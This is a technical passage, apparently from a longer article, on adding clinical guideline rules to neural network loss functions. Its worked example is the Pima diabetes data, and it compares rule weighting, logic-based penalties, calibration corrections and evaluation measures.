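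The added weight can also affect predictions for the 45 women whose readings fall just short of rule 1, of whom 36 percent developed diabetes. If the whole shift for α = 1.5 carried over to them, their prediction would rise from 0.36 to 0.58, and the network would classify them all as diabetic although most stayed healthy. About two thirds of the shift would be enough to take them past 0.5. The formula cannot predict how much carries over, because that depends on the size of the network, the length of training and the other six inputs. Conversely, covered women near the edge of the rule get less than the full shift, because training on their uncovered neighbours lowers their predictions.

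### Risks that come out too high

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks come true at the stated rate. The rule-weighted loss sacrifices calibration by design for covered patients. A doctor who reads "85 percent" will take it as the patient's actual risk, but for the average woman under rule 1 the figure should be 70 percent.

Medical statisticians have warned against a similar practice, in which developers rebalance a dataset because few patients have the disease. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* studied logistic regression, which is in effect a network with only the last unit. Rebalancing did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk, but it made them strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and the effect was worse the rarer that outcome was. In the paper's example, a model overstates the risk that an ovarian tumour is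 malignant, and a doctor may then refer the patient for specialised surgery too quickly.

Because the shift has a known size, a developer can subtract it. For a woman under rule 1, the corrected score is z − log(1 + α). In probabilities, that is

corrected risk = p / (1 + α − αp)

which turns 0.85 back into 0.70 when α = 1.5. For a woman under rule 2 the program adds log(1 + α) instead, and for everyone else it leaves the score alone.

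Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived the same correction for weights that apply to a whole class of patients. They tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2 percent of which showed pneumonia, giving the pneumonia cases 50, 90 or 99 percent of the relative weight. Only the networks trained at 50 percent, the ordinary loss, were calibrated. The others overestimated the risk by very nearly the amount the formula predicts, and the correction restored calibration. At 99 percent, the formula implies that a patient with a 1 percent risk should get a prediction of 50 percent.

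*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a smaller case, a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the coronary arteries in Kawasaki disease, an illness mainly of young children. Its developers had duplicated the rare cases for training, and the resulting model predicted about 18 times as many events as occurred (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.054). Shifting every patient's log-odds by one constant brought the ratio to 1.00, although with few events the confidence interval still ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The model continued to overestimate risk in the high-risk range, so a single constant does not always correct predictions at every level of risk.

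The rule-weighted loss is harder to correct than either of these because it shifts predictions only for patients the rule covers, and the network smooths the jump at the rule's edge. If the network gives 0.75 to two women with a glucose of 150, one with a BMI of 30.0 and the other with a BMI of 29.9, the correction lowers the first to 0.55 and leaves the second at 0.75, wrongly giving the heavier woman the lower risk. The correction is exact only if the network learned the prediction that minimizes the loss on both sides of the edge.

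A perfect correction would also remove the rule's influence on the risks, because the corrected network would give the same risks as an ideal data-only network. A hospital that wants both calibrated risks and the guideline's influence on decisions has to show doctors the corrected risk and use the lower cut-off for the yes-or-no answer.

### When the weights stop mattering

Everything so far assumes that similar patients get similar predictions, so a diabetic woman and a healthy woman with nearly the same readings must get the same probability. A large network trained for long enough can instead use a small difference in age or blood pressure to give the first 0.99 and the second 0.01. Both losses are then close to zero, so multiplying one of them by 2.5 changes very little.

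Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed how far this goes. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, 5,000 of each, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weight and the answers. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on a given test image. For comparison, networks that had the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement somewhat easier.)

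The shift in log-odds helps to explain why the weight's effect fades. When the network classifies a patient correctly with a large margin m, meaning a score far on the correct side of zero, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by 2.5 gives e^(−(m − 0.92)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 0.92. That is a big change early in training, when scores lie between −2 and 2. If the network can fit every patient, it keeps lowering the loss by moving all its scores further from zero. Once scores reach 30 or −30, a difference of 0.92 hardly moves the boundary between the two answers.

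Byrd and Lipton drew on earlier proofs about simple linear networks. These show that when a straight boundary can separate the data, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of how the effect of weighting fades.

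Weights can have little effect even on medical data, where patients with the same readings can have different outcomes. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by giving 5 percent of the training images the wrong label, so that no general rule could separate the two classes perfectly. The network memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights still had surprisingly little effect. Their effect depends on whether the network can fit its training records. With about 690 women in each training set, a large enough network probably could.

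#### Regularisation and early stopping

L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, both common in training, can preserve some of the effect of weighting patients. L2 regularisation penalises large network weights, which stops the scores from growing without limit, so a shift of 0.92 stays noticeable. It restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and which developers often use for the same purpose, restored none, presumably because it does not limit the size of the network weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

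The effect of α now depends on the size of the L2 penalty, which the derivation does not determine. If two hospitals both report α = 1.5, the guideline may still influence their networks to quite different degrees.

The other choice is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, separate common from rare ones by step 150, and tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it improved on all four digits together, and the results were balanced by step 70.

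They then analysed a simplified model in which the time needed to learn each distinction can be calculated exactly. With the ordinary loss, the gap between the first and last distinctions learned grows with the imbalance. When common classes are ten times as large as rare ones, the last distinction takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first. With suitable weights, it takes at most about 1.4 times as long, however strong the imbalance. In this model, training eventually reaches the same final result with either loss. The weights affect what the network learns first, and that effect remains if training stops early. The model uses squared error and describes only the training examples, so it explains the pattern but does not give a stopping time for a clinical network.

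When a network neither fits every example nor has unlimited data, weights work, but less strongly than the simple formula implies. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case by retraining only the last layer of a network, which has few adjustable numbers. They looked for the weight on the rarer class that makes the error rates of the two classes equal. If the rarer class is 20 percent of the data, the textbook answer is 4, the ratio of 80 to 20, but their formula gives 7 for a layer with 20 adjustable numbers per 100 examples. Above 40 per 100, no weight is large enough to make the error rates equal. The formula assumes idealised bell-shaped data, but in tests on photographs the best weight also rose as the number of examples fell.

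Their goal, equal error rates, differs from a guideline's, so the numbers do not apply here. But a given α probably still achieves less when there are fewer patients per adjustable number. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding examples kept its effect where weighting did not, but discarding is a poor remedy for small medical datasets. To imitate α = 1.5, a developer would have to discard about 340 of the 568 women whom the rules get wrong or do not cover. Stromberg and colleagues also found that weighting beat discarding, especially when data were scarce.

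The weights seem to have kept their effect in the diabetes networks, which are small and were trained for fewer than 900 steps (25 passes in batches of 20). The networks' agreement with the guideline's correct answers also rose as α rose, which would not have happened if the weights had lost their effect. A larger network, or the same one trained for 1,000 passes, might behave differently at the same α.

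To check whether the weights have faded, a developer can train a data-only network alongside the rule-weighted one. For each woman under rule 1 in the held-out data, the developer subtracts the data-only network's score from the rule-weighted network's score. If the loss works as derived, the average difference at α = 1.5 should be close to 0.92. A difference near zero means that the weights have faded and the network has learned almost nothing from the guideline beyond what it would have learned from the records.

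## Penalising predictions that contradict the guideline

The rule-weighted loss treats a woman whose record contradicts the rule as an ordinary patient. The main alternative adds a second error for every covered patient and measures it against the rule's answer r, whatever the record shows:

loss = L(y, p) + λ · L(r, p)  if r is 1 or 0
loss = L(y, p)  if r = N/A

Both terms use binary cross-entropy. The second term is the rule penalty, and the developer chooses its strength, λ. The penalty is −λ · log(p) for a woman under rule 1 and −λ · log(1 − p) for a woman under rule 2.

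Where the rule is right, r equals y, so the two terms add up to (1 + λ) · L(y, p). This sum equals the rule-weighted loss with α = λ. The two methods therefore differ only for patients for whom the rule is wrong. In the Pima data, these are the 65 women who met the conditions of rule 1 and stayed healthy.

### Training against the record

With the penalty, the gradient on the score is (p − y) + λ(p − r). The woman in the earlier example, with a BMI of 34 and a glucose of 150, stayed healthy and has a predicted risk of 0.30. Under the rule-weighted loss, her gradient is +0.30, and one training step lowers her predicted risk to 0.24. With a penalty of λ = 1.5, her gradient is 0.30 + 1.5 × (0.30 − 1) = −0.75, and the same step raises her predicted risk to about 0.47, further from her actual outcome.

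The push stops when the prediction reaches 0.60, because 0.60 + 1.5 × (0.60 − 1) = 0. Cross-entropy is linear in the outcome, so the two terms add up to 1 + λ times the cross-entropy against a blended outcome, (y + λr) / (1 + λ). For this woman, the blended outcome is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. In effect, the penalty changes the recorded outcomes that contradict the guideline and leaves the others unchanged.

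This matters for large networks, in which the effect of weighting can fade during long training. The penalty changes the target itself, so longer training only brings the 65 women closer to 0.60. (For the women the rule gets right, the penalty is still just a weight and can fade like one.)

For a group of similar women under rule 1, of whom a fraction η develop diabetes, setting the average gradient to zero gives

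p* = (η + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Actual risk η | Weighting, α = 1.5 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

At 70 percent, the average risk under rule 1, the two methods at strength 1.5 nearly agree. They differ more where the rule is weak. With the penalty, the best prediction reaches 0.5 when η = (1 − λ)/2, which is 25 percent at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1. So from λ = 1 upwards, the ideal network classes every woman under rule 1 as diabetic, even if nobody with her readings has ever developed the disease. With weighting, the cut-off is 1 / (2 + α), which shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero.

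If a hospital sets λ to 1 or more, the network gives the same yes-or-no answers for covered patients as the two-line rule program. It adds only a ranking of these patients, which is compressed because all their predicted risks lie between λ/(1 + λ) and 1.

A developer can recover the actual risk with η = (1 + λ)p − λ, but this correction multiplies any error in p by 1 + λ. If the network has not quite reached its best prediction, the result can be an impossible value. At λ = 1.5, for example, a prediction of 0.55 gives a risk of −12.5 percent.

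The way the code averages the penalty can also change the effective λ unnoticed. Training normally averages the data term over all patients. If the code averages the penalty over only the covered patients, and 265 of 768 women are covered, each covered woman's penalty counts 2.9 times as much as intended. A λ of 0.35 in the code is then enough for the penalty to override the records.

The penalty has the practical advantage of needing no recorded outcome, so a hospital can apply it to covered patients whose five years of follow-up haven't ended. Weighting can't use these patients. But without an outcome, nothing in the loss offsets the penalty for these patients, so each one moves the prediction further towards the rule's answer.

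### Logic formulas as penalties

Researchers who combine logic with neural networks derive such penalties from logical formulas, by calculating how far the network's outputs are from satisfying them. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", which is false only when A holds and B does not. The methods differ in how they turn this into a number, but most of the differences disappear when the guideline's conditions are measured values.

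Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output of the network as the probability of an independent coin toss. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tosses satisfy the formula. If A has probability a and B has probability c, the rule fails with probability a(1 − c), so the loss is

−log(1 − a(1 − c))

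For rule 1, a program reads BMI and glucose from the record, so a is either 1 or 0. The loss is −log(c) when a = 1, where c is the predicted risk p, and −log(1), or zero, when a = 0. In both cases the loss equals the rule penalty. This match is deliberate, since the team derived the loss from axioms, one of which requires it to match cross-entropy for a single yes-or-no statement.

The semantic loss is more useful when a network has many outputs that constrain one another. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the constraint that each image shows exactly one digit. The constraint raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. When all the images were labelled, it made almost no difference (99.34 against 99.36 percent). The diabetes network can't benefit in this way because its single output can't violate a constraint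 of that kind.

#### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with truth values between 0 and 1. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), classifiers supply the truth values of basic statements such as "this patient has diabetes", and training adjusts the classifiers to make a whole set of formulas as true as possible. The set can also include the recorded outcomes, written as formulas.

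*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists five common fuzzy versions of "if A then C". If a and c are the truth values of A and C, all five give 1 when a = 0 and c when a = 1. So when the conditions are measured, the truth value of rule 1 for a woman it covers is p, and the natural penalty is 1 − p, the amount by which the rule falls short of being fully true.

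This straight-line penalty is gentler than −log(p). Its gradient on the score is −p(1 − p), which almost vanishes for a confident contradiction, as it did for squared error. For the healthy woman at 0.30 with λ = 1.5, the penalty contributes −0.315 and her record contributes +0.30, so the two almost cancel. At p = 0.5, the slope of −log(p) has magnitude 2 and the slope of 1 − p has magnitude 1. The straight-line penalty therefore needs twice the λ to carry a group of women across the cut-off, and it overrides all records from λ = 2 instead of λ = 1. A penalty strength copied from one paper into another method can therefore have quite a different effect.

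Logic Tensor Networks also need to combine the truth values for individual patients into one for "for all patients". The usual formula, which *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) also uses, is one minus a generalised mean of the errors, where each error is one minus a patient's truth value. A higher exponent makes the formula stricter. Suppose the rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three women. With an exponent of 1, the result is the plain average, 0.70. With an exponent of 2, it is 1 − √((0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49)/3) = 0.59, because the worst case counts for more. The worst cases are often healthy women whom the guideline's rule gets wrong, so a high exponent concentrates training on the rule's exceptions.

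#### DL2

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for training networks with logical constraints that builds its loss from comparisons. The statement "x is at most y" gives a penalty of max(x − y, 0), "and" adds two penalties, and "or" multiplies them. The loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that DL2 has no separate translation for "if A then B" and uses "not A, or B" instead.

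If the conclusion of rule 1 is "p is at least 0.5", its penalty is max(0.5 − p, 0), or 0.20 for the woman at 0.30. "Not A" means that her glucose is below 126 or her BMI below 30. Her glucose exceeds the limit by 24 and her BMI by 4, so the penalty for the whole rule is the product 24 × 4 × 0.20 = 19.2. For a woman with the same predicted risk, a glucose of 130 and a BMI of 31, it is only 4 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.8. Nobody chose this 24-fold difference, and the size of the penalty also depends on the units. With glucose in mmol/L, the first woman's penalty falls from 19.2 to about 1.1. Fischer and colleagues had a related problem when they combined terms of very different sizes, because the optimiser reduced one term and neglected the other. For a guideline, it is safer to check the conditions in the rule program and apply only max(0.5 − p, 0) to the women the rule covers.

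The penalty is still useful because it stops applying once the prediction is on the rule's side of the cut-off. A group with an actual risk of 70 percent keeps its prediction of 0.70. The penalty distorts predictions only for groups in which fewer than half become ill. The table compares the methods at a strength of 1.5, all with cross-entropy on the records.

| Method | Added term for a woman under rule 1 | Gradient, healthy woman at 0.30 | Best prediction at 10% risk | At 30% | At 70% |
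|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | none, but agreeing records count 2.5 times | +0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Semantic loss | −λ log(p) | −0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Fuzzy truth value | λ(1 − p) | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| DL2, conclusion only | λ max(0.5 − p, 0) | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

#### Distillation and answer-set programs

In 2016, Hu and colleagues proposed a different method, which Dash and colleagues describe as distillation that transfers rules into a network's weights. At each step, the program builds a "teacher" by shifting the network's prediction towards the rule. With one rule of strength C, it multiplies the odds of the rule's answer by e^C, so C = 1.5 raises a prediction of 0.30 to 0.66. The network then trains on a mixture of the record and the teacher's prediction. If both count equally, the target for our healthy woman is 0.33.

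This is the blended outcome again, except that the rule contributes 0.66 where the plain penalty contributes 1, and the rule's contribution changes as the network learns. Fischer and colleagues criticise the method because it can't express constraints on the size of outputs, such as requiring one probability to exceed another. A diagnostic rule that ends in "diabetes" or "healthy" doesn't need such constraints.

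Answer-set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the conclusions consistent with a set of rules. Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024) use it in *Symbolic-AI-Fusion Deep Learning (SAIF-DL)* to find violations during training. The solver's output is yes or no, which gives training no gradient, so they replace it with a smooth measure of how badly a prediction breaks the rule and add λ times the total of this measure to the loss. For rules as short as the two diabetes rules, the solver does the same job as the program that computes r.

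They tested the idea on 1,000 artificial points with two coordinates between 0 and 1. A point belongs to class 1 if its coordinates add up to more than 1, and the rule assigns class 1 to every point whose first coordinate exceeds 0.8. With the penalty, agreement with the rule rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and accuracy from 89.3 to 92.7 percent. But the rule is right for only about 90 percent of the points it covers. If agreement means the share of covered points that the network puts in class 1, a perfect network would score about 0.90, so the penalised network repeated some of the rule's errors. The gain in accuracy is probably partly due to the short training of 20 passes, since a straight line separates the classes perfectly and the network without the penalty was still far from finding it.

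### When the network can deny the condition

The methods stop being interchangeable once the condition is itself a prediction. Suppose nobody recorded the BMI of a woman with a glucose of 150, and the network has a second output that estimates whether she is obese. It gives obesity a probability of 0.9 and diabetes 0.3. Since her glucose is known, rule 1 reduces to "if obese, then diabetes". The product version of the fuzzy implication, named after Reichenbach, gives a truth value of

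1 − a + ac = 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

The semantic loss uses the same number, since it takes the logarithm of 1 − a(1 − c).

Training can repair this in two ways. Raising the diabetes prediction to 0.9 brings the truth value to 0.91. Lowering the obesity estimate to 0.1 brings it to 0.93 but leaves her predicted risk of diabetes unchanged. The second repair satisfies the rule by making its condition nearly false, so the rule then has no influence on her diagnosis.

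Whether the rule mainly raises the diabetes estimate or lowers the obesity estimate depends on the patient. The truth value rises by a per unit of c and falls by 1 − c per unit of a. Converted to the two scores, the push on the diabetes output here is 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.19, and the push against the obesity output is 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.06, so the rule mostly works as intended for this woman. For a woman with an obesity estimate of 0.2 and a diabetes risk of 0.05, the pushes are about 0.01 and 0.15. Patients like her, who are usually the majority, hardly contradict the rule, yet nearly all of its effect on them is to lower the obesity estimate.

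He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this implication bias and show it with coloured shapes. The data contained four colours, each always paired with one shape, and the network had labels only for the shapes. The researchers added a single rule linking blue and circles. The network had recognised blue correctly at the start, but after training it avoided predicting blue for any object, and in one version it also got some shapes wrong. Many objects were neither blue nor round, and each contributed a small gradient. The researchers propose ignoring or shrinking the rule's loss for examples where it is already small. They report that this beats the unmodified losses, especially with few labels or an incomplete set of rules.

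Van Krieken and colleagues are less troubled when a network satisfies a rule by lowering the probability of its condition. Their example is the rule "all ravens are black". If a network reports a raven that is not black, the label "raven" is more likely to be the mistake, because non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens. On that reasoning, lowering the condition's probability is often the right correction.

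Both arguments seem sound for their own cases. Which one applies to a guideline depends on what counts as evidence about the condition. If a network detects a tumour on a scan but the biopsy is negative, it is reasonable to doubt the scan result. But a low predicted risk of diabetes is poor evidence that a woman isn't obese. For a rule like this one, a developer can hold the condition fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the obesity estimate of 0.9 only scales the gradient on the diabetes output.

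The choice of fuzzy formula also affects the result here. For the same woman, the five formulas give truth values between 0.30 and 0.40. One of them, the Gödel implication, equals c whenever a is greater than c and never changes the condition. That may suit a guideline, but *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) explains that this formula raises the conclusion at full strength even when the network gives both the condition and the conclusion a low probability. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software package for Logic Tensor Networks, offers the Gödel operators alongside two other sets, so users have to choose between them.

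In the most recent comparison, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), fuzzy logics consistently did worse than DL2 and two other logics. The paper suggests this is because, in most fuzzy logics, improving one part of a formula may not improve the score of the whole. For example, if the score of "rule 1 and rule 2 and rule 3" is the lowest of the three truth values, training corrects only the worst violation at each step. This problem doesn't arise when the rules' conditions are measured and at most one rule applies to each patient. The paper cautions that the choice of intervals in its experiments may also have influenced the results.

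Semantic loss has a weakness when several outputs are uncertain, because it treats them as independent. Suppose half the women in a group are obese, and exactly those women develop diabetes. The rule always holds, and if nothing else is known about a woman, 0.5 is the correct probability for both obesity and diabetes. The formula still gives a truth value of 0.75, and the network can reduce the loss only by becoming more certain than it should be. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that such networks minimise the loss only by fixing some of their outputs at 0 or 1. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the bias comes from a truncated version of the loss, and that in practice the semantic loss is used with an ordinary data loss, which can counteract it. The data loss helps when outcomes are recorded for most patients. *Incorporating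 Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) avoids the assumption by having the network predict a probability for every combination of conditions and outcome, with zero for the combinations the rules forbid.

### Rules about the direction and size of an effect

Many medical statements give only the direction of a risk, such as "Older patients are at greater risk of heart disease." A −log(p) penalty would overstate this one, because the penalty is smallest when the model predicts a risk of 1 for every older patient.

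*Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Singapore's research agency A*STAR, covers both kinds. Its general loss multiplies a penalty for violating the conclusion by an indicator that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set λ to 1 throughout.

Only one of their three tests uses the penalty −log(p). That test used 5,703 flight recordings from 19 aircraft and the rule that a long delay between parts of the braking system makes a fault more likely. With the rule, the F1 score for the faults of interest rose from 46.5 to 49.0 percent, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.0 over ten runs. The test set had 20 such faults, so the gain amounts to about half a fault.

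For the other two tests, the program raises the value in question by a random amount and compares the two predictions. If f is the prediction for the real record and f′ the one for the altered record, the penalty is

max(f − f′ + δ, 0)

where δ is a small margin. Suppose the program raises a woman's BMI from 34 to 36 and δ is 0.01. If her predicted risk goes from 0.30 to 0.33, the penalty is zero. If it falls to 0.29, the penalty is 0.02. The penalty leaves the level of her risk to the data, so it can't override the records in the way −log(p) does.

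On 1,000 records of German bank customers, this rule improved the prediction of bad credit, and the improvement was larger with less training data. The medical experiment used 70,000 patients, half of them with cardiovascular disease, and three rules: the risk rises with systolic blood pressure above 129.5, with age above 50 and with BMI above 25. The researchers kept 80 percent of the patients for testing and trained on up to 7,000. The patient numbers in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

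| Training patients | Accuracy without rules | With three rules | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56.6% | 68.6% | 12.0 |
| 35 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 6.1 |
| 175 | 70.2% | 71.5% | 1.3 |
| 700 | 72.0% | 72.3% | 0.35 |
| 7,000 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 0.11 |

The rules helped a great deal when there was almost no training data, but with 700 patients, about the size of a Pima training set, the gain was within the spread between runs. With the smallest training set, seven patients, accuracy ranged from 63.4 to 68.9 percent depending on δ. The team chose its δ of 0.01 after seeing those figures, so the result slightly overstates how well the method works. A comparison with the rules alone would have been informative, since the network can't have learned much from seven patients' records.

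When there are several rules, a second small network learns how much weight to give each one for each patient, with the weights adding up to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that they had to tie these weights to a prior judgement about which rule is best. Otherwise, the largest weight went to the rule with the smallest penalty, which is the rule the network already follows. Tying the weights to this judgement raised accuracy in the smallest setting from 64.3 to 68.6 percent.

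#### Odds ratios from published studies

Epidemiologists often know more than the direction of an effect. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, may report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of disease change when a risk factor rises by one unit. Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues (2025), in *SEANN*, turn such numbers into penalties. The program lowers one input by a step h, asks the network for a prediction q, works out what the published ratio implies for the original patient, and penalises the squared difference from the network's actual prediction p:

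(OR^h · q / (OR^h · q − q + 1) − p)²

With an odds ratio of 2, a step of one unit and q = 0.30, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, which implies a risk of 0.46. If the network predicts 0.35, the penalty is 0.11², or about 0.012. Unlike a threshold rule, this penalty has no jump at a BMI of 30 and applies to every patient.

The team proposes weighting each term by the logarithm of its sample size, divided by the sum of all the logarithms. For the patient data, the sample size is the number of rows times the number of columns. With 600 patients, three variables and a meta-analysis of 100,000 people, the patient data get a weight of 0.39 and the published ratio gets 0.61. The logarithm keeps a huge meta-analysis from overwhelming a small hospital dataset.

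Each experiment uses artificial data on 1,000 patients, in which fish lowers the risk of a disease, mercury raises it, and people who eat more fish take in more mercury. The researchers then damaged the data, in the odds-ratio version by deleting values at random and filling the gaps with averages. With nothing deleted, the ordinary network and SEANN ranked patients about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.999 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. SEANN did better with a quarter of the values missing (0.975 against 0.930) and with half missing (0.95 against 0.915). It also recovered the true effects of the inputs better in the damaged data, but somewhat worse in the complete data, where its total error was 0.137 against the ordinary network's 0.083.

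The most interesting test removed fish intake. In the version for a continuous outcome, which uses regression coefficients instead of odds ratios, the ordinary network estimated a protective effect for mercury, because mercury acted as a proxy for the missing fish intake. Adding a penalty based on the published coefficient for mercury reduced the error in its estimated effect from 1.32 to 0.013. Guideline rules may well help most when records are misleading because they lack an important variable. But the penalties contained the true coefficients the team had used to generate the data, whereas real odds ratios come from other populations and depend on which other factors each study adjusted for. Guimbaud and colleagues also warn that the odds-ratio loss can become numerically unstable during training.

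### Clinical uses of logic in training

*A Logic Tensor Network-Based Neurosymbolic Framework for Explainable Diabetes Prediction* applies fuzzy rules to the Pima data and adjusts the rules' thresholds during training. The framework reportedly has higher accuracy and AUC than six conventional methods, including a standalone neural network. Those comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the medical rules and how much from the extra adjustable parameters. Testing the framework with the thresholds fixed at their clinical values would separate the two effects.

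Learnable thresholds also bring back the problem that training can satisfy a rule by making its condition false. To adjust a threshold t, a program has to replace the hard test "glucose at least t" with a smooth one, typically the sigmoid of k(glucose − t). With k = 0.1 and t = 126, a woman with a glucose of 150 meets the condition to a degree of 0.92. If training moves t to 200, the degree falls to 0.01 and the rule hardly applies to her. Raising the threshold always makes rule 1 truer, so training on that rule alone would push t upwards until the rule covered nobody. A developer can prevent this by adding the opposite rule, that a glucose below t means "healthy", which becomes truer as t falls. With both rules, t settles near the glucose at which the network's predictions switch between healthy and diabetic. This could even correct the mistake of applying a fasting threshold to two-hour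 readings, but the threshold would then come from the data on the 768 women instead of a guideline.

*Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework* uses rules whose conditions are uncertain. The A/T/N framework classifies people by signs of amyloid, tau and neurodegeneration, and different biomarkers for the same sign can disagree. Networks estimate the probability of each sign, and a probabilistic logic program combines these probabilities. In one example rule, a person with all three signs has Alzheimer's disease with probability 0.95.

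Attaching a probability to the rule would also improve the diabetes penalty. Rule 1 is right for 70 percent of the women it covers, so a developer could set r to 0.7 where the plain penalty uses 1. The best prediction for a group with an actual risk of 70 percent is then 0.70 at any λ, and a healthy woman's target at λ = 1.5 drops from 0.60 to 0.42. The penalty would pull predictions for unusual patients towards their group's average without changing that average. But if the 0.7 comes from the same training records, the guideline supplies only the grouping, so a figure from an outside study would be more useful.

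Rules in other recent systems are looser. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Predicting Treatment Outcomes in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, from 2025, includes the rule that if drusen, the deposits under the retina, grow by more than 25 percent in six months, the risk of a form of retinal wasting rises over the next twelve months. This rule gives only the direction of the change in risk, so comparing two predictions fits it better than −log(p). *A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring*, from 2026, uses eight thresholds for vital signs to guide a network that detects abnormal readings. The thresholds come from commonly used ranges, and the paper states that clinicians have not validated them as diagnostic rules. They also apply only to the last moment of each recording, so a dangerous heart rate that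 returns to normal just before the end triggers none of them.

*Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, also from 2026, describes an eye-disease system in which a language model extracts diagnoses and procedures from clinical notes. Because the extracted information may be ambiguous or wrong, the developers chose Logic Tensor Networks, whose truth values between 0 and 1 can carry that uncertainty into the rules. But the logic mainly checks the extracted information against administrative requirements and makes no predictions of its own.

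## Measuring adherence, accuracy and calibration

Adding guideline rules to the loss changes how often the network agrees with the guideline, how many cases it detects, how many false alarms it raises, and how well its predicted risks match reality. Some of these improve while others get worse, so which network looks better can depend on the measure someone picks after seeing the results. Sirocchi and colleagues compared their two diabetes networks on ten measures. At α = 1.5, the rule-weighted network did significantly better on five and significantly worse only on precision, the share of "diabetes" predictions that are right. They found that the conventional measures did not show which network was better, and preferred the rule-weighted one because of its relative accuracy, a measure they introduced in the same paper.

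A developer can avoid this by writing down, before training, which measure is decisive and how much worse the hospital would let the others get. For the Pima data, the plan might require a relative accuracy above 0.95 on women held out for testing, with at most 20 more false alarms than a data-only network. It should also name the comparison models and the cutoff, and say how α will be chosen without using the test records.

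Sirocchi and colleagues divided the 768 women into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth until every group had served as the test group. They repeated this with nine other divisions, which gave 100 networks of each kind. A test group has about 77 women, and the rules are right for only about 20 of them, so the prediction for one of those 20 can change relative accuracy by about five percentage points. Any two training sets share most of their women, so the 100 results are not independent. An ordinary t-test would assume they are and overstate the certainty, so the team used a corrected version.

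### Relative accuracy

Relative accuracy is the share of the guideline's correct answers that the network also gets right. If r is the rules' answer, y the recorded outcome and ŷ the network's yes-or-no prediction,

relative accuracy = (patients with r = y = ŷ) / (patients with r = y)

Relative sensitivity does the same for patients with the disease only, and relative specificity for those without it.

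In the Pima data, the rules are right for about 152 diabetic and 48 healthy women. The data-only network has a relative sensitivity of 87.3 percent and a relative specificity of 100 percent, so it correctly classifies about 133 of the 152 and all 48, or 181 of 200 (0.90). The rule-weighted network correctly classifies 145 of the 152 and all 48, or 193 of 200 (0.97). The whole improvement comes from about 12 diabetic women under rule 1.

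Anyone implementing relative specificity should check how the code handles N/A, the result when no rule applies. The published formula counts healthy women for whom the rules' answer is not "diabetes". Read literally, this includes the 387 healthy women whom no rule covers, but the reported 100 percent is possible only if they are excluded. The data-only network raises about 75 false alarms, and only 65 healthy women meet rule 1, so at least ten of the false alarms must be among the 387.

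### The other 568 women

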